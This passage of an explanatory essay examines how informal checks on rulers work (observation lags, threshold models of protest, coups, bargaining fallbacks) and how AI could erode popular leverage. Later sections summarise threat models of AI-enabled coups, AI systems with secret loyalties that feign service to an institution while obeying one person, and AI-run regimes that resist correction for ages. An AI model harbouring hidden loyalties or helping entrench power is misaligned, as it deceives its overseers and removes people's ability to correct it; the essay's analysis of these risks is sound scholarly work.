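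The rise is so small because of the third player. If nobody could respond until the delay was over, the same payoffs would require a δ of 0.577. In Kinateder's game, the alert player retaliates immediately and cuts the cheater's payoff to 2, which is less than the 3 from honesty. A δ of 0.5 is therefore enough however long the others take to find out, as long as every player has at least one observer who sees the cheating at once. This is encouraging for informal checks, since news of an abuse may only have to reach one supplier or one military unit in time. But that observer's retaliation must be enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a single clerk seldom has that much power over a government.

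Reports may also reach people at different times, so that nobody knows who has heard what. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate. If every report arrives within six days, the players can treat each day of the week as a separate game. They respond to Monday's conduct on the following Monday, when everyone has seen the evidence. This requires each player to care about what happens a week ahead. In the example with the ruler, waiting seven rounds before retaliating requires a δ of about 0.906 instead of 0.9, so a little extra patience makes up for one more round of delay.

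Faster reports can even reduce cooperation if they are unreliable. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares reports that arrive quickly with reports that accumulate before anyone sees them. When players can observe one another perfectly, a shorter delay helps cooperation, just as greater patience does. When they observe one another imperfectly and are already very patient, a shorter delay always reduces the scope for cooperation.

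Quick feedback also needs good evidence, because an owner who expects punishment whatever he does has little reason to stay honest. Suppose a daily river test gives a bad reading on 10 per cent of clean days and on 50 per cent of days when a tannery dumps chemicals. If the townspeople boycott the tannery after any bad reading, they have a 65 per cent chance of punishing an innocent owner within ten days. If they collect ten readings and boycott only when four or more are bad, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, and they still catch a steady polluter 83 per cent of the time. Instant accusations on social media may be fast but poor evidence.

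Quick feedback also helps the powerful cooperate. Economists use the same reasoning to explain price-fixing. In the simplest case, a firm that undercuts its rivals wins the whole market once and then faces a permanent price war. Two equal firms can keep prices high if δ is at least 0.5, while three need about 0.67 and ten need 0.9. Collusion is easier when firms can quickly see one another's prices. The United States government has bought vaccines in bulk to discourage such collusion, because larger and rarer auctions give each supplier more to gain from undercutting and delay any retaliation. A public record of what the few leading AI companies are doing would help citizens watch them, but it could also help the companies keep an agreement among themselves.

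### When punishment stops hurting

The results so far depend on punishment leaving the ruler worse off than honesty would. The ruler's payoff under punishment, P, is what it can get when the community refuses to cooperate. A higher P shortens the tolerable lag, as the table shows for T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9.

| Ruler's payoff under punishment (P) | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
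| 1 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 1.00 | none |
| 4 | 2.00 | none |

If P is above R, the right-hand side is greater than 1. The left-hand side is always below 1 because δ is below 1, so neither a shorter lag nor more patience can keep the ruler honest. With P at 4, the ruler gets 5 until the community notices and 4 for ever after, both more than the 3 it got by being honest. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because P exceeds R. An employer would be in this position if it could replace its whole workforce with AI and earn more than it does by paying the agreed wages. Even if the workers learned of every broken promise within seconds, they would have nothing to threaten the employer with.

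Better information can make up for weak leverage only while some leverage remains. Quick feedback therefore also helps people respond while their refusal still hurts the ruler. The formula misses this benefit because it holds P fixed, whereas a ruler may use the undetected rounds to stockpile supplies, buy machines or replace disloyal officers, each of which raises P. If people find out after P has passed R, they have lost the ability to punish the ruler as well as a few rounds' payoffs.

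### How refusal spreads through a crowd

A single person can rarely punish a ruler, so most informal checks require people to act together. In the earlier example of 100 officials, everyone had the same reasons to refuse an unlawful order. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, let people differ by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A reckless person may have a threshold of 0, and a cautious person with a family to feed a threshold of 80.

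Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins a single rioter. Granovetter joked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one point in one person's threshold.

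The sensitivity does not depend on the artificially neat sequence in this example. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lay close to the average, no more than about six people joined. When he spread them out just past a critical point (a standard deviation of about 12.2), nearly 100 joined, though the average had not changed. He also considered random crowds of 100 from a large city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. In 37 per cent of such crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14 per cent, exactly one person is willing to start and nobody has a threshold of 1. So over half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole has the mix of thresholds that would bring everyone out.

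Silence is therefore poor evidence that people accept what a ruler is doing, and widespread anger does not guarantee resistance. Repeated opportunities to protest make resistance more likely. If each occasion has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a large protest, ten independent occasions have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one.

The model also implies that a ruler would want to arrest the people with the lowest thresholds. In the original crowd, removing the person with threshold 50 still leaves 50 people in the street, while removing the person with threshold 1 leaves only one. A few early arrests can prevent resistance that mass arrests could not stop later. But the ruler has to know who has a low threshold.

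### Why talking makes resistance sturdier

Two later works suggest that resistance is less fragile than Granovetter's crowds imply. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to each person's behaviour in his model. This made groups less sensitive to small differences in their membership and made their behaviour easier to predict. A chance action can make up for a gap in the thresholds. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, a single person joining on impulse would have set off the rest.

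The game theorist Michael Chwe changed a different assumption, that people watch what others do but never discuss what they are willing to do. Chwe (1996) let people tell their contacts about their thresholds before anyone acts, and concluded that models like Granovetter's overstate how fragile collective action is. In the crowd that stopped at one, two people now have a threshold of 2. If they talk, each learns that the other will join as long as two others act. Since the window-breaker will act anyway, they can join together, making three rioters. The remaining 97 then follow one by one, so a single two-way conversation raises the number of rioters from 1 to 100. In a later version of the work, Chwe wrote that the extreme sensitivity of models like Granovetter's depends heavily on assuming that communication is never reciprocal.

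It also matters who talks to whom. In Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, a person revolts only if the total number of rebels reaches her threshold. Take four officials, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, each of whom will refuse an order only if sure that at least three of the four will refuse. They all know who talks to whom. Suppose first that they talk in a ring: Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, and Dev with Ana. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three. But Ben has not talked to Dev, and Ana has not talked to Carla. For all Ana knows, Carla has told Ben that she will never refuse, in which case Ben could count only on Ana and himself and would obey. Ana can't be sure of Ben, so she obeys, and the other three obey for the same reason.

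Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all talk to one another, and Dev talks only to Ana. There are still four conversations, but each of the first three now knows that the other two are willing, knows that they know it, and so on, so all three refuse. Chwe calls such a group a clique and shows that cliques produce the common knowledge that collective action needs. In his model, close-knit ties work best when thresholds are low, because a small clique is then enough to start collective action. Looser ties that reach across a society work better when thresholds are high and many people must know about one another.

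Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that rallies and ceremonies do the same for much larger numbers of people. Everyone at a rally sees the speaker and sees that everyone else does too. A million people who read the same report alone at home may know as much about the ruler but far less about what the others know.

These models assume that people become more willing to act as others join, but this is not always true. In a field experiment around a Hong Kong protest, some people became less likely to turn out when they learned that more of their peers planned to. Real people may also not reason as far as Ana does, so researchers have tested such models on volunteers.

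### Hidden opinions and rulers who distort the news

People often conceal their thresholds. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for giving in to social or political pressure by expressing a view one does not hold. A person weighs the discomfort of lying against the punishment for honesty, and under a harsh ruler many will lie. Each then sees mostly apparent loyalists and concludes that she is nearly alone in opposing the ruler.

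Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who carry them out, yet look inevitable afterwards. Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Once the ruler starts to fall, those who secretly opposed him say so, and some others pretend that they did too.

Proposed remedies that rely on shared knowledge usually involve sharing facts about what the powerful are doing. Kuran's work suggests that people may need facts about one another more. If 80 of the 100 officials privately object to an order but each believes that only 20 do, another leaked memo about the order will change little. An anonymous poll might change a lot, although an official who objects in a poll may still obey when her job is at stake. Concealing their opinions also protects resisters, because a ruler who doesn't know each person's threshold for resisting doesn't know whom to arrest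 first. Software that could reliably infer people's real opinions from their behaviour would remove that protection.

A ruler can also distort what people believe about his strength. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models an uprising that succeeds only if enough citizens join, but they do not know how many that is. Each citizen receives signals about the regime's ability to resist, and the regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know this, but they cannot simply discount the propaganda, because the amount of it depends on the regime's actual strength, which is what they are trying to find out.

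Better information has two opposite effects. If the number of signals stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the regime is harder to overthrow, because citizens rely more on a source that seems accurate and distorting it becomes more useful to the regime. If the number of signals grows instead, the regime is easier to overthrow, because it has more sources to distort and needs more resources to do so. The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in controlling information, which needs few more resources to distort a thousand sources than to distort ten.

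A single excellent national news service would be a doubtful safeguard, because a ruler who captured it would inherit its reputation. Many independent sources are safer if each takes separate effort to corrupt. AI could remove that advantage, since a system that can write propaganda for one website can write it for a million. Edmond's result predates today's AI and doesn't estimate the effort involved, but it suggests measuring how much more effort it takes to corrupt each additional source.

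*Communication Technology and Protest* (2020) uses models to explain many observed links between communication technology, hostility to a regime, protest and censorship. New technology does not necessarily help protesters. If it reveals that the regime is more popular than citizens thought, fewer of them will expect a protest to succeed.

### Coups and the problem of secrecy

Coup plotters face the same coordination problem as resisters. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, contrasts his theory with two older ones. One treats coups as battles, which the side with more military power wins, and the other treats them as elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats them as coordination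 games, won by whoever convinces the officers that the rest of the army has already chosen a side.

That is why plotters so often seize the main radio station. Every unit learns from the broadcast that the coup has happened and that the other units have heard the news too. Australian Outlook describes how plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". The bluff comes true if enough officers believe it, because none of them wants to be on the losing side.

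Public opinion may therefore be of little use in predicting whether a coup will succeed. Good Authority's reviewer once used surveys showing strong support for democracy in Lesotho to argue that another coup there was unlikely. After an exchange with Singh, she concluded that she had been wrong to treat earlier opinion as a guide. Opposition to military rule restrains officers only if they expect people to act on it before the new rulers look secure.

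An encrypted app lets people organise without the other side listening, whether they are officials planning a refusal or officers planning a coup. A ban would hurt the officials more, because plotters inside an army may have secure military equipment. Free use of the app does not help both groups equally either, since one group usually has to be much larger than the other.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it cannot stop a member of the group from passing it on. Suppose each person who knows of a plan has a 2 per cent chance of betraying it, independently of the others. A plot of 10 people then has an 18 per cent chance of exposure, while a refusal that needs 40 people has a 55 per cent chance. Secrecy favours projects that need few people, and a seizure of power may need far fewer than a mass refusal. (Exposure is usually worse for plotters, who may face a firing squad,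 and resisters can often plan openly in a free country.)

Secrecy also makes common knowledge harder to achieve, as in the earlier example of fifty private conversations. False names, small cells and messages that delete themselves protect the 40 officials but stop them from counting one another. Plotters solve this by staying secret until they have seized the radio station and then telling everybody at once. Resisters can use a conditional pledge in a similar way. Each official signs a refusal and gives it to a keeper, who publishes them all together only once there are 40, so that no official is exposed as one of only five.

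The keeper then becomes the weak point, because the ruler may bribe the keeper, steal the list, or submit 35 false signatures so that five real objectors believe many others object too. A system that proves how many real officials have signed without revealing their names would reduce the danger, but the officials would have to trust whoever verified that the signers were real. They would also need a way to publish the result without the ruler blocking it. Secure communication is therefore most useful when people can choose when to move from a private channel to a public one.

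### What a better fallback buys

Resistance works by withholding something the ruler needs, so its strength depends on what each side would have without an agreement. In a simple bargaining model, suppose a ruler and a community can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the ruler can still get 20 alone and the community gets nothing. Agreement therefore adds 80. If they split that gain equally, the ruler gets 20 + 40 = 60 and the community gets 40.

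The equal split is a standard assumption. John Nash derived it in 1950 from a few conditions, including that two parties in identical positions should get the same. A community that is running out of food would probably have to accept less, because it cannot wait long for a deal.

Now the community installs solar panels, grows more of its own food and runs its own computers, so that it could live on 30 without the ruler. The gain from agreement falls to 50, and the community gets 30 plus half of that gain, or 55. It is 15 better off even though it never uses its fallback, because it can now refuse a bad offer. This is the best case for self-reliance. A village, for example, may get better terms from the grid because it could disconnect.

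AI could raise the ruler's fallback too. If automated factories and offices let the ruler get 80 alone, a deal with a community that has no fallback adds only 20, and the community gets half of that, 10. If the community can get 30 alone, the two fallbacks add up to 110, more than the 100 they could produce together. No deal is then acceptable to both, so each side takes its fallback.

| Ruler's fallback | Community's fallback | Gain from agreement | Ruler ends with | Community ends with |
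|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | none | 80 | 30 |

Self-reliance is worth slightly more to the community in the AI case, where it raises the community's payoff from 10 to 30, than in the earlier case, where the increase is from 40 to 55. But it no longer improves the terms of an agreement, because there is no agreement. The community can still support itself, but it has lost its say in what the ruler does. The first agreement left the ruler with 60, so once the ruler can get 80 alone, it prefers the community's withdrawal to keeping that agreement. This is the same failure as P rising above R in the repeated game.

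The result depends on joint output staying at 100. If AI also makes people more productive, so that the ruler and community could together produce 200, a community with no fallback would get 60 and one with a fallback of 30 would get 75, even though the ruler could still get 80 alone. People keep their leverage as long as the ruler would lose enough output by dealing with nobody. A forecast of what AI can do is not enough to determine that loss.

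Bargaining separately also weakens communities. Suppose ten identical communities with no fallbacks work with the original ruler, who gets 20 if they all leave. If only one leaves, the other nine make up half its output, and the total falls from 100 to 95. A community bargaining alone can therefore threaten the ruler with a loss of only 5. It gets half of that, so the ten receive 25 in total. If they bargain as one, they can threaten a loss of 80 and receive 40, but they have to solve the coordination problem first.

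### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman studied the same choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A threat to leave can make voice more effective, because managers listen to members they fear losing. But exit can also weaken voice. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements.

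Self-reliance makes exit easier. When the ruler's fallback is 20 and the community's is 0, the ruler would lose 40 of its 60 if the community left, so it has reason to respond to a complaint backed by a threat to leave. When the fallbacks are 80 and 30, the ruler loses nothing if the community leaves. Hirschman noticed that a comfortable monopoly may welcome some competition because it draws away the most troublesome customers. A ruler with enough machines might likewise be glad to see the most independent-minded citizens leave to live on their own solar power, and those who stayed would have fewer allies.

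Exit is still valuable because people who can leave don't have to accept cruelty in order to eat, and a community outside the ruler's control can preserve skills and records that others may need later. But exit cannot stop the ruler from mistreating those who remain, or from polluting the air that everyone breathes.

Even the fallback of 30 is safe only if the ruler cannot take it. If seizing the community's land and equipment costs the ruler 10, the ruler ends up with 80 + 30 − 10 = 100 and the community with nothing. If seizure costs 40, a ruler who cares only about output will leave the community alone. Self-reliance therefore needs a defence, whether physical, legal or provided by allies, and that defence has to improve as machines make seizure cheaper. A ruler may also attack at a loss if a free community sets an example that others might follow. The fallback must also be independent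 of the ruler. Solar panels with software that the ruler can switch off remotely would count towards the 30 in ordinary years but provide nothing if the ruler switched them off during a quarrel.

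## Arguments and estimates about how AI weakens popular leverage

In the bargaining example, people lost their say in what the ruler did once machines let the ruler produce 80 alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will push real economies and governments towards the same position even if nobody intends it. This is the main argument against relying on informal checks, because those checks depend on the leverage that people would lose.

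### How being needed has protected people

Economies, states and cultures have, with terrible exceptions, given people much of what they want. This is partly because people push for it by means such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. Whoever ran them therefore had to keep people alive, fairly skilled and fairly willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more. They say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

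In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people get their spending money from work, and firms make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Firms then have less reason to make what former workers want, and they lose little revenue if people with little money boycott them.

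Workers replaced by earlier machines moved to jobs the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs displaced workers would move to. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, high wages are a poor sign that workers' leverage is safe, since wages would peak shortly before workers lost it.

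People could lose influence without becoming poor. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending, paid for by dividends and a basic income, grows from 70 to 140. Households are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 per cent to 14 per cent, and most of the economy serves someone or something other than households. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

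They apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and act on an ideology, it can outlive the people it harms. AI that selects and summarises the news would also filter what citizens learn about each other's views.

### Taxes, soldiers and protest

Governments have needed their citizens' money, military service and everyday compliance. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army, although scholars disagree about how much conscription contributed to democracy.

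Taxes would probably be the first of these sources of leverage to weaken. Suppose 90 per cent of a government's revenue comes from wages and from what wage earners buy. A general strike that stops all of it for a week costs the government about 1.7 per cent of its yearly revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax and the workers' share falls to 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government about 0.2 per cent, a ninth as much, for the same sacrifice by the strikers.

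Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. Together, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, so it cannot treat them or their families too badly. Each of them can also refuse an order. Automation weakens both restraints. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader could make an AI workforce loyal to himself alone. In the earlier example, an unlawful order failed if at least 40 of 100 officials refused it. If AI replaces 70 of them, the remaining 30 cannot stop the order, even if they all refuse and each is certain the others will.

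Davidson and colleagues also describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which might appear to serve an institution while serving one person. Such loyalties would undermine shared knowledge too, because nobody could tell from the official chain of command whom the systems would obey in a crisis.

Protest has been the last resort when other restraints on power fail. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state could use AI surveillance to predict unrest and break it up before it puts pressure on anyone. Economists have begun to measure this effect in China. A state that could tell from messages and movements who was likely to start a protest would need few arrests and little visible violence to prevent one.

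These losses may happen at different times. A government may automate its tax office years before its infantry, and until then it still depends on soldiers. But it could pay those soldiers well without relying on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil money already use it to keep the army and the elite loyal.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions keep one another in line can also spread harm from one to another. If companies stop needing workers, voters can tax the companies, and if officials misuse the revenue, the press can expose them. But companies that grow rich by replacing workers could also use their money to influence the law and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

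A rescue can also leave people vulnerable in a different way. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every adult a basic income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But the government would no longer rely on its citizens' taxes, and it could threaten to cut off the payments that people in a protesting town live on. It would be harder to withdraw the same income if it came from shares that people owned.

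Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps people in its military command may fear a rival that does not. Each decision to hand control to AI can therefore be sensible for the person who makes it. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough.

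The argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about its speed. It depends on AI being able to do nearly everything people do at lower cost, and on competition strong enough that organisations that keep human workers lose out. If some essential work still needs people, those workers may even gain leverage for a while. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help show how far the change has gone, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For informal checks, the most useful measurement would be how much an organisation loses when its people walk out.

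### Oil money and AI money

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse institutions and government, which economists call the "resource curse". A state funded by oil can neglect its schools and still pay its bills. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to be similarly tempted to neglect ordinary people when wealth comes from data centres, because investing in them would no longer be profitable.

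The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate how much AI weakens popular leverage. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and police stations, while AI could replace many of those workers too. But an oil state can sell oil abroad and ignore customers at home, whereas an AI company that sells mainly to households would lose revenue if those households had no money, at least until it found other buyers.

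Drago and Laine also use ancient history to argue that technology changes who holds power. Bronze weapons were effective but the metal was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and massed infantry displaced the elite. They draw the example from work by MacInnes and colleagues, whose model explains why a society may be unable to refuse a harmful arrangement. In the model, a new technology that could improve people's lives may still leave them worse off if the states that use it to win wars are the ones that treat their people badly.

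Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It has a large oil income and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. The state saves much of the money in a public investment fund, and under a spending rule, governments should withdraw no more than roughly the fund's expected long-run return. Voters can see how much a government withdraws, and rival parties can object.

This example has two limits. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and found its first big oil field in 1969, so it had been a full democracy for more than half a century before the money arrived. A country with weak courts and a captive press would begin with weaker checks on its government. Norway also still needs its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, their taxes pay for much of the budget, and the army and hospitals would stop without them. Norway shows that a democracy can manage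 a large windfall while its citizens keep their leverage, but it has never had to manage one after they lost it.

The reply also depends on formal checks, since Norway's parliament created the fund by law and controls withdrawals from it. Informal checks probably helped keep politicians to the rule, but Norway's example doesn't show whether they would have worked alone.

Drago and Laine do not treat the intelligence curse as certain. They accept that cultures, governments and institutions are slow to change, but think incentives tend to prevail in the long run. A society that acts while its institutions still work may therefore have time to change those incentives.

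### When headquarters knows what the locals know

People on the spot have leverage partly because they know things that their superiors don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on this kind of knowledge. A planner cannot know which machine in a factory jams in damp weather or which customer will pay late, and cannot gather millions of such facts before they change. Even a planner with good intentions would do better to leave many decisions to people on the spot.

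In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument when AI becomes very powerful. They use a property-rights model, which assumes that no contract can settle every situation in advance, so it matters who has the right to decide when something unexpected happens. Hayek's reasoning favours giving that right to the local person when her knowledge is inalienable, meaning that nobody can transfer it to someone else.

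AI can change where decisions are best made by turning unwritten know-how into records that others can use and by letting one decision-maker process more information. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, describes an organisation with a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". Once headquarters has the locals' knowledge and can coordinate their work, it has less need to let them decide.

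An example with invented numbers shows how the channels interact. A chain of hardware shops earns 100 when each manager decides what to stock. If headquarters decided for all of them, coordinated orders would add 15 but mistakes about local demand would cost 30, leaving 85, so the managers keep the decision. An AI system then analyzes the managers' calls and notes and captures most of what they know, which cuts the cost of mistakes to 10. Central control now earns 100 + 15 − 10 = 105, or 115 if better processing also raises the value of coordination to 25. Better processing without the managers' knowledge would earn only 95, so in this example headquarters needs that knowledge before it can earn more by overruling them.

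The managers also lose bargaining power. Before the AI system arrives, they can cost the chain 15 by walking out together and leaving headquarters to decide. Once it arrives, headquarters does better without their judgement. The managers may have helped cause this by explaining their work to the software, since each manager's notes seemed harmless on their own.

*The Economic Institutions of Artificial Intelligence* disputes the wider conclusion. It accepts that AI can ease the limits of human reasoning by processing large amounts of data, but argues that central planning would still fail, for a country or a firm, because AI cannot solve the knowledge problem that Hayek and Ludwig von Mises described. On Hayek's view, much economic knowledge does not exist as data that a planner could collect. For example, a shopper may not know how much she would pay for a new kind of lamp until she sees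 one next to its price, so a planner could not have recorded that preference beforehand.

This is a good objection to running a whole economy from one office, but it is a weaker reason to expect popular leverage to survive. A ruler can leave prices and shops alone while using AI to collect taxes and watch the opposition. A wasteful central system may also suit a ruler who cares more about control than output. The shop example assumes that headquarters is trying to maximize profit, but a dictator might accept 85 instead of 100 to ensure that no manager could defy him.

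AI can also give citizens know-how. The economist Lionel Page suggests in *AI and democracy* (2026) that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Easier checking would shorten the feedback lag and improve shared knowledge, but it would not by itself give citizens anything to withhold as leverage.

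### The people a ruler would still need

No dictator has ever been able to govern without censors, police and officials, and the most capable of these subordinates are often the most dangerous to him. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains that rulers have therefore tended to choose loyal mediocrities and accept bad government as a result. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers rulers two ways to avoid this trade-off, by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

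A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials still had enough leverage to remove a system that threatened them, though they may have used that leverage to protect corruption.

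A ruler who replaces people with AI comes to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it, and cannot judge their work because it is too technical. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes removed them. An engineer who runs a surveillance system can delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail on the day of a coup. The Russian government seems to understand how hard such people are to replace. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

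Many autocracies would have to rent their AI from abroad, which also gives foreigners leverage over them. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The shutdown would have disrupted an autocracy whose ministries ran on those models, but also an independent newspaper that relied on them.

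Gunitsky's point that AI systems still need engineers to run them weakens the claim that AI frees rulers from depending on people. But this dependence does little for the public, because a few engineers can sell their cooperation to the ruler or to his rival. In Kinateder's model, the alert observer protected everyone by choosing to punish cheating. Engineers may be able to do the same but not want to. Gunitsky also limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and reports meeting a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

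### Regimes that could outlast their founders

Bad governments have usually ended eventually, so people who could not resist today had some hope of resisting in twenty years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove that hope. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper claims that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

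One argument is that a world government with advanced AI could avoid several of the causes that brought down past governments. Foreign powers invaded them or showed their citizens that people elsewhere lived better. Leaders died and their successors had other ideas. New technology favoured new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Supporters launched coups or let revolutions succeed. By contrast, a world government would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems that never age would not need successors. AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals would not join a coup, and a rebellion without help from inside would have to defeat machines that outnumbered it.

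Ageing may limit dictators' time in power less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most of a regime's stability would therefore have to come from removing threats other than ageing.

The AI systems running a regime could also drift from their original goals if they keep learning. Proposed safeguards include resetting the systems to an earlier, tested state and having several copies vote. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of going astray, the chance that a majority does so is about 0.03 per cent, but voting doesn't help if all three share the same flaw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that drift can be prevented than they are of their claims about storing goals and suppressing rivals, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

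Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over time. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If automation cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance of lasting fifty years rises to 95 per cent, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is more than one in three. The earlier calculation about repeated protests assumed that each new opportunity was as good as the last, but opportunities might get worse under an AI regime that kept improving its defences.

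The essay is about whether such a regime is feasible and contains little about whether anyone would want one. Its claim about millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution. But a ruler could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more later. Self-preservation might be a sufficient motive, because AI could cause so much upheaval within a single lifetime that leaders would seek stability just to survive.

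### Central control as a choice

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote *All Watched Over*, replies that central control of AI is a choice, a useful correction to the claim that AI "causes" concentration. The same software could serve only a president, or it could give a capable assistant to a court, an auditor and an opposition party. *AI-Enabled Coups*, though more pessimistic, supports this point. Its remedies include rules about who may legitimately use AI for what, technical measures to enforce those rules, and access for several independent bodies so that no leader has the only capable system.

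But it matters who gets to choose. An army that could divide control among several commanders may fear losing to an enemy with only one, and a company that could share its models may fear losing profits. Kulveit and colleagues would answer Barak that such pressures determine the choice unless people coordinate against them. They could still prove wrong in practice, since countries have sometimes accepted mutual limits on weapons. The disagreement is about whether people can coordinate while they still have leverage.

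Drago and Laine want to deliberately keep people powerful by developing AI that helps them create economic value and by making sure that no government or company has a monopoly. They prefer this to relying on wealth handed out from above because they distrust any arrangement in which people have no power, however comfortable. Their proposal resembles Buterin's d/acc but gives more weight to work and income. Its main difficulty is that a tool that makes a person more productive may also produce the data that lets a company replace her later, as in the hardware shops.

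Even after people's labour had lost its value, law could preserve their power through votes, property and rights that AI systems help to enforce. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all change except from endorsed sources, such as democratic voting. Techniques that could preserve a tyranny might therefore also protect democratic elections. Such legal protections would be a formal check, and people would have to secure them while they still had the power to insist on them.

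A minority view is that concentrated power might turn out well. A single dominant authority could end arms races, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction and stop the competition that pushes people out of decision-making. It might also be generous, because it would have to give up little. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, a ruler who gave away 1 per cent of output would give people ten times what the whole world produces now.

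Drago and Laine observe that people have no recourse if the single actor is corrupt, or if power later passes to someone who is. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future. Moral diversity has drawbacks, but it allows moral trade, in which groups with different values each give up what matters little to them for what matters more. If one powerful group cares mainly about wilderness and another about cities, each can give up land that the other values more. Under a single ruler who cares only about cities, nobody with power would bargain for the wilderness. Because nobody could correct the ruler afterwards, the case for benign concentration depends on choosing the right one the first time, and the process that selects rulers has seldom favoured humble people.

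### Estimates by route

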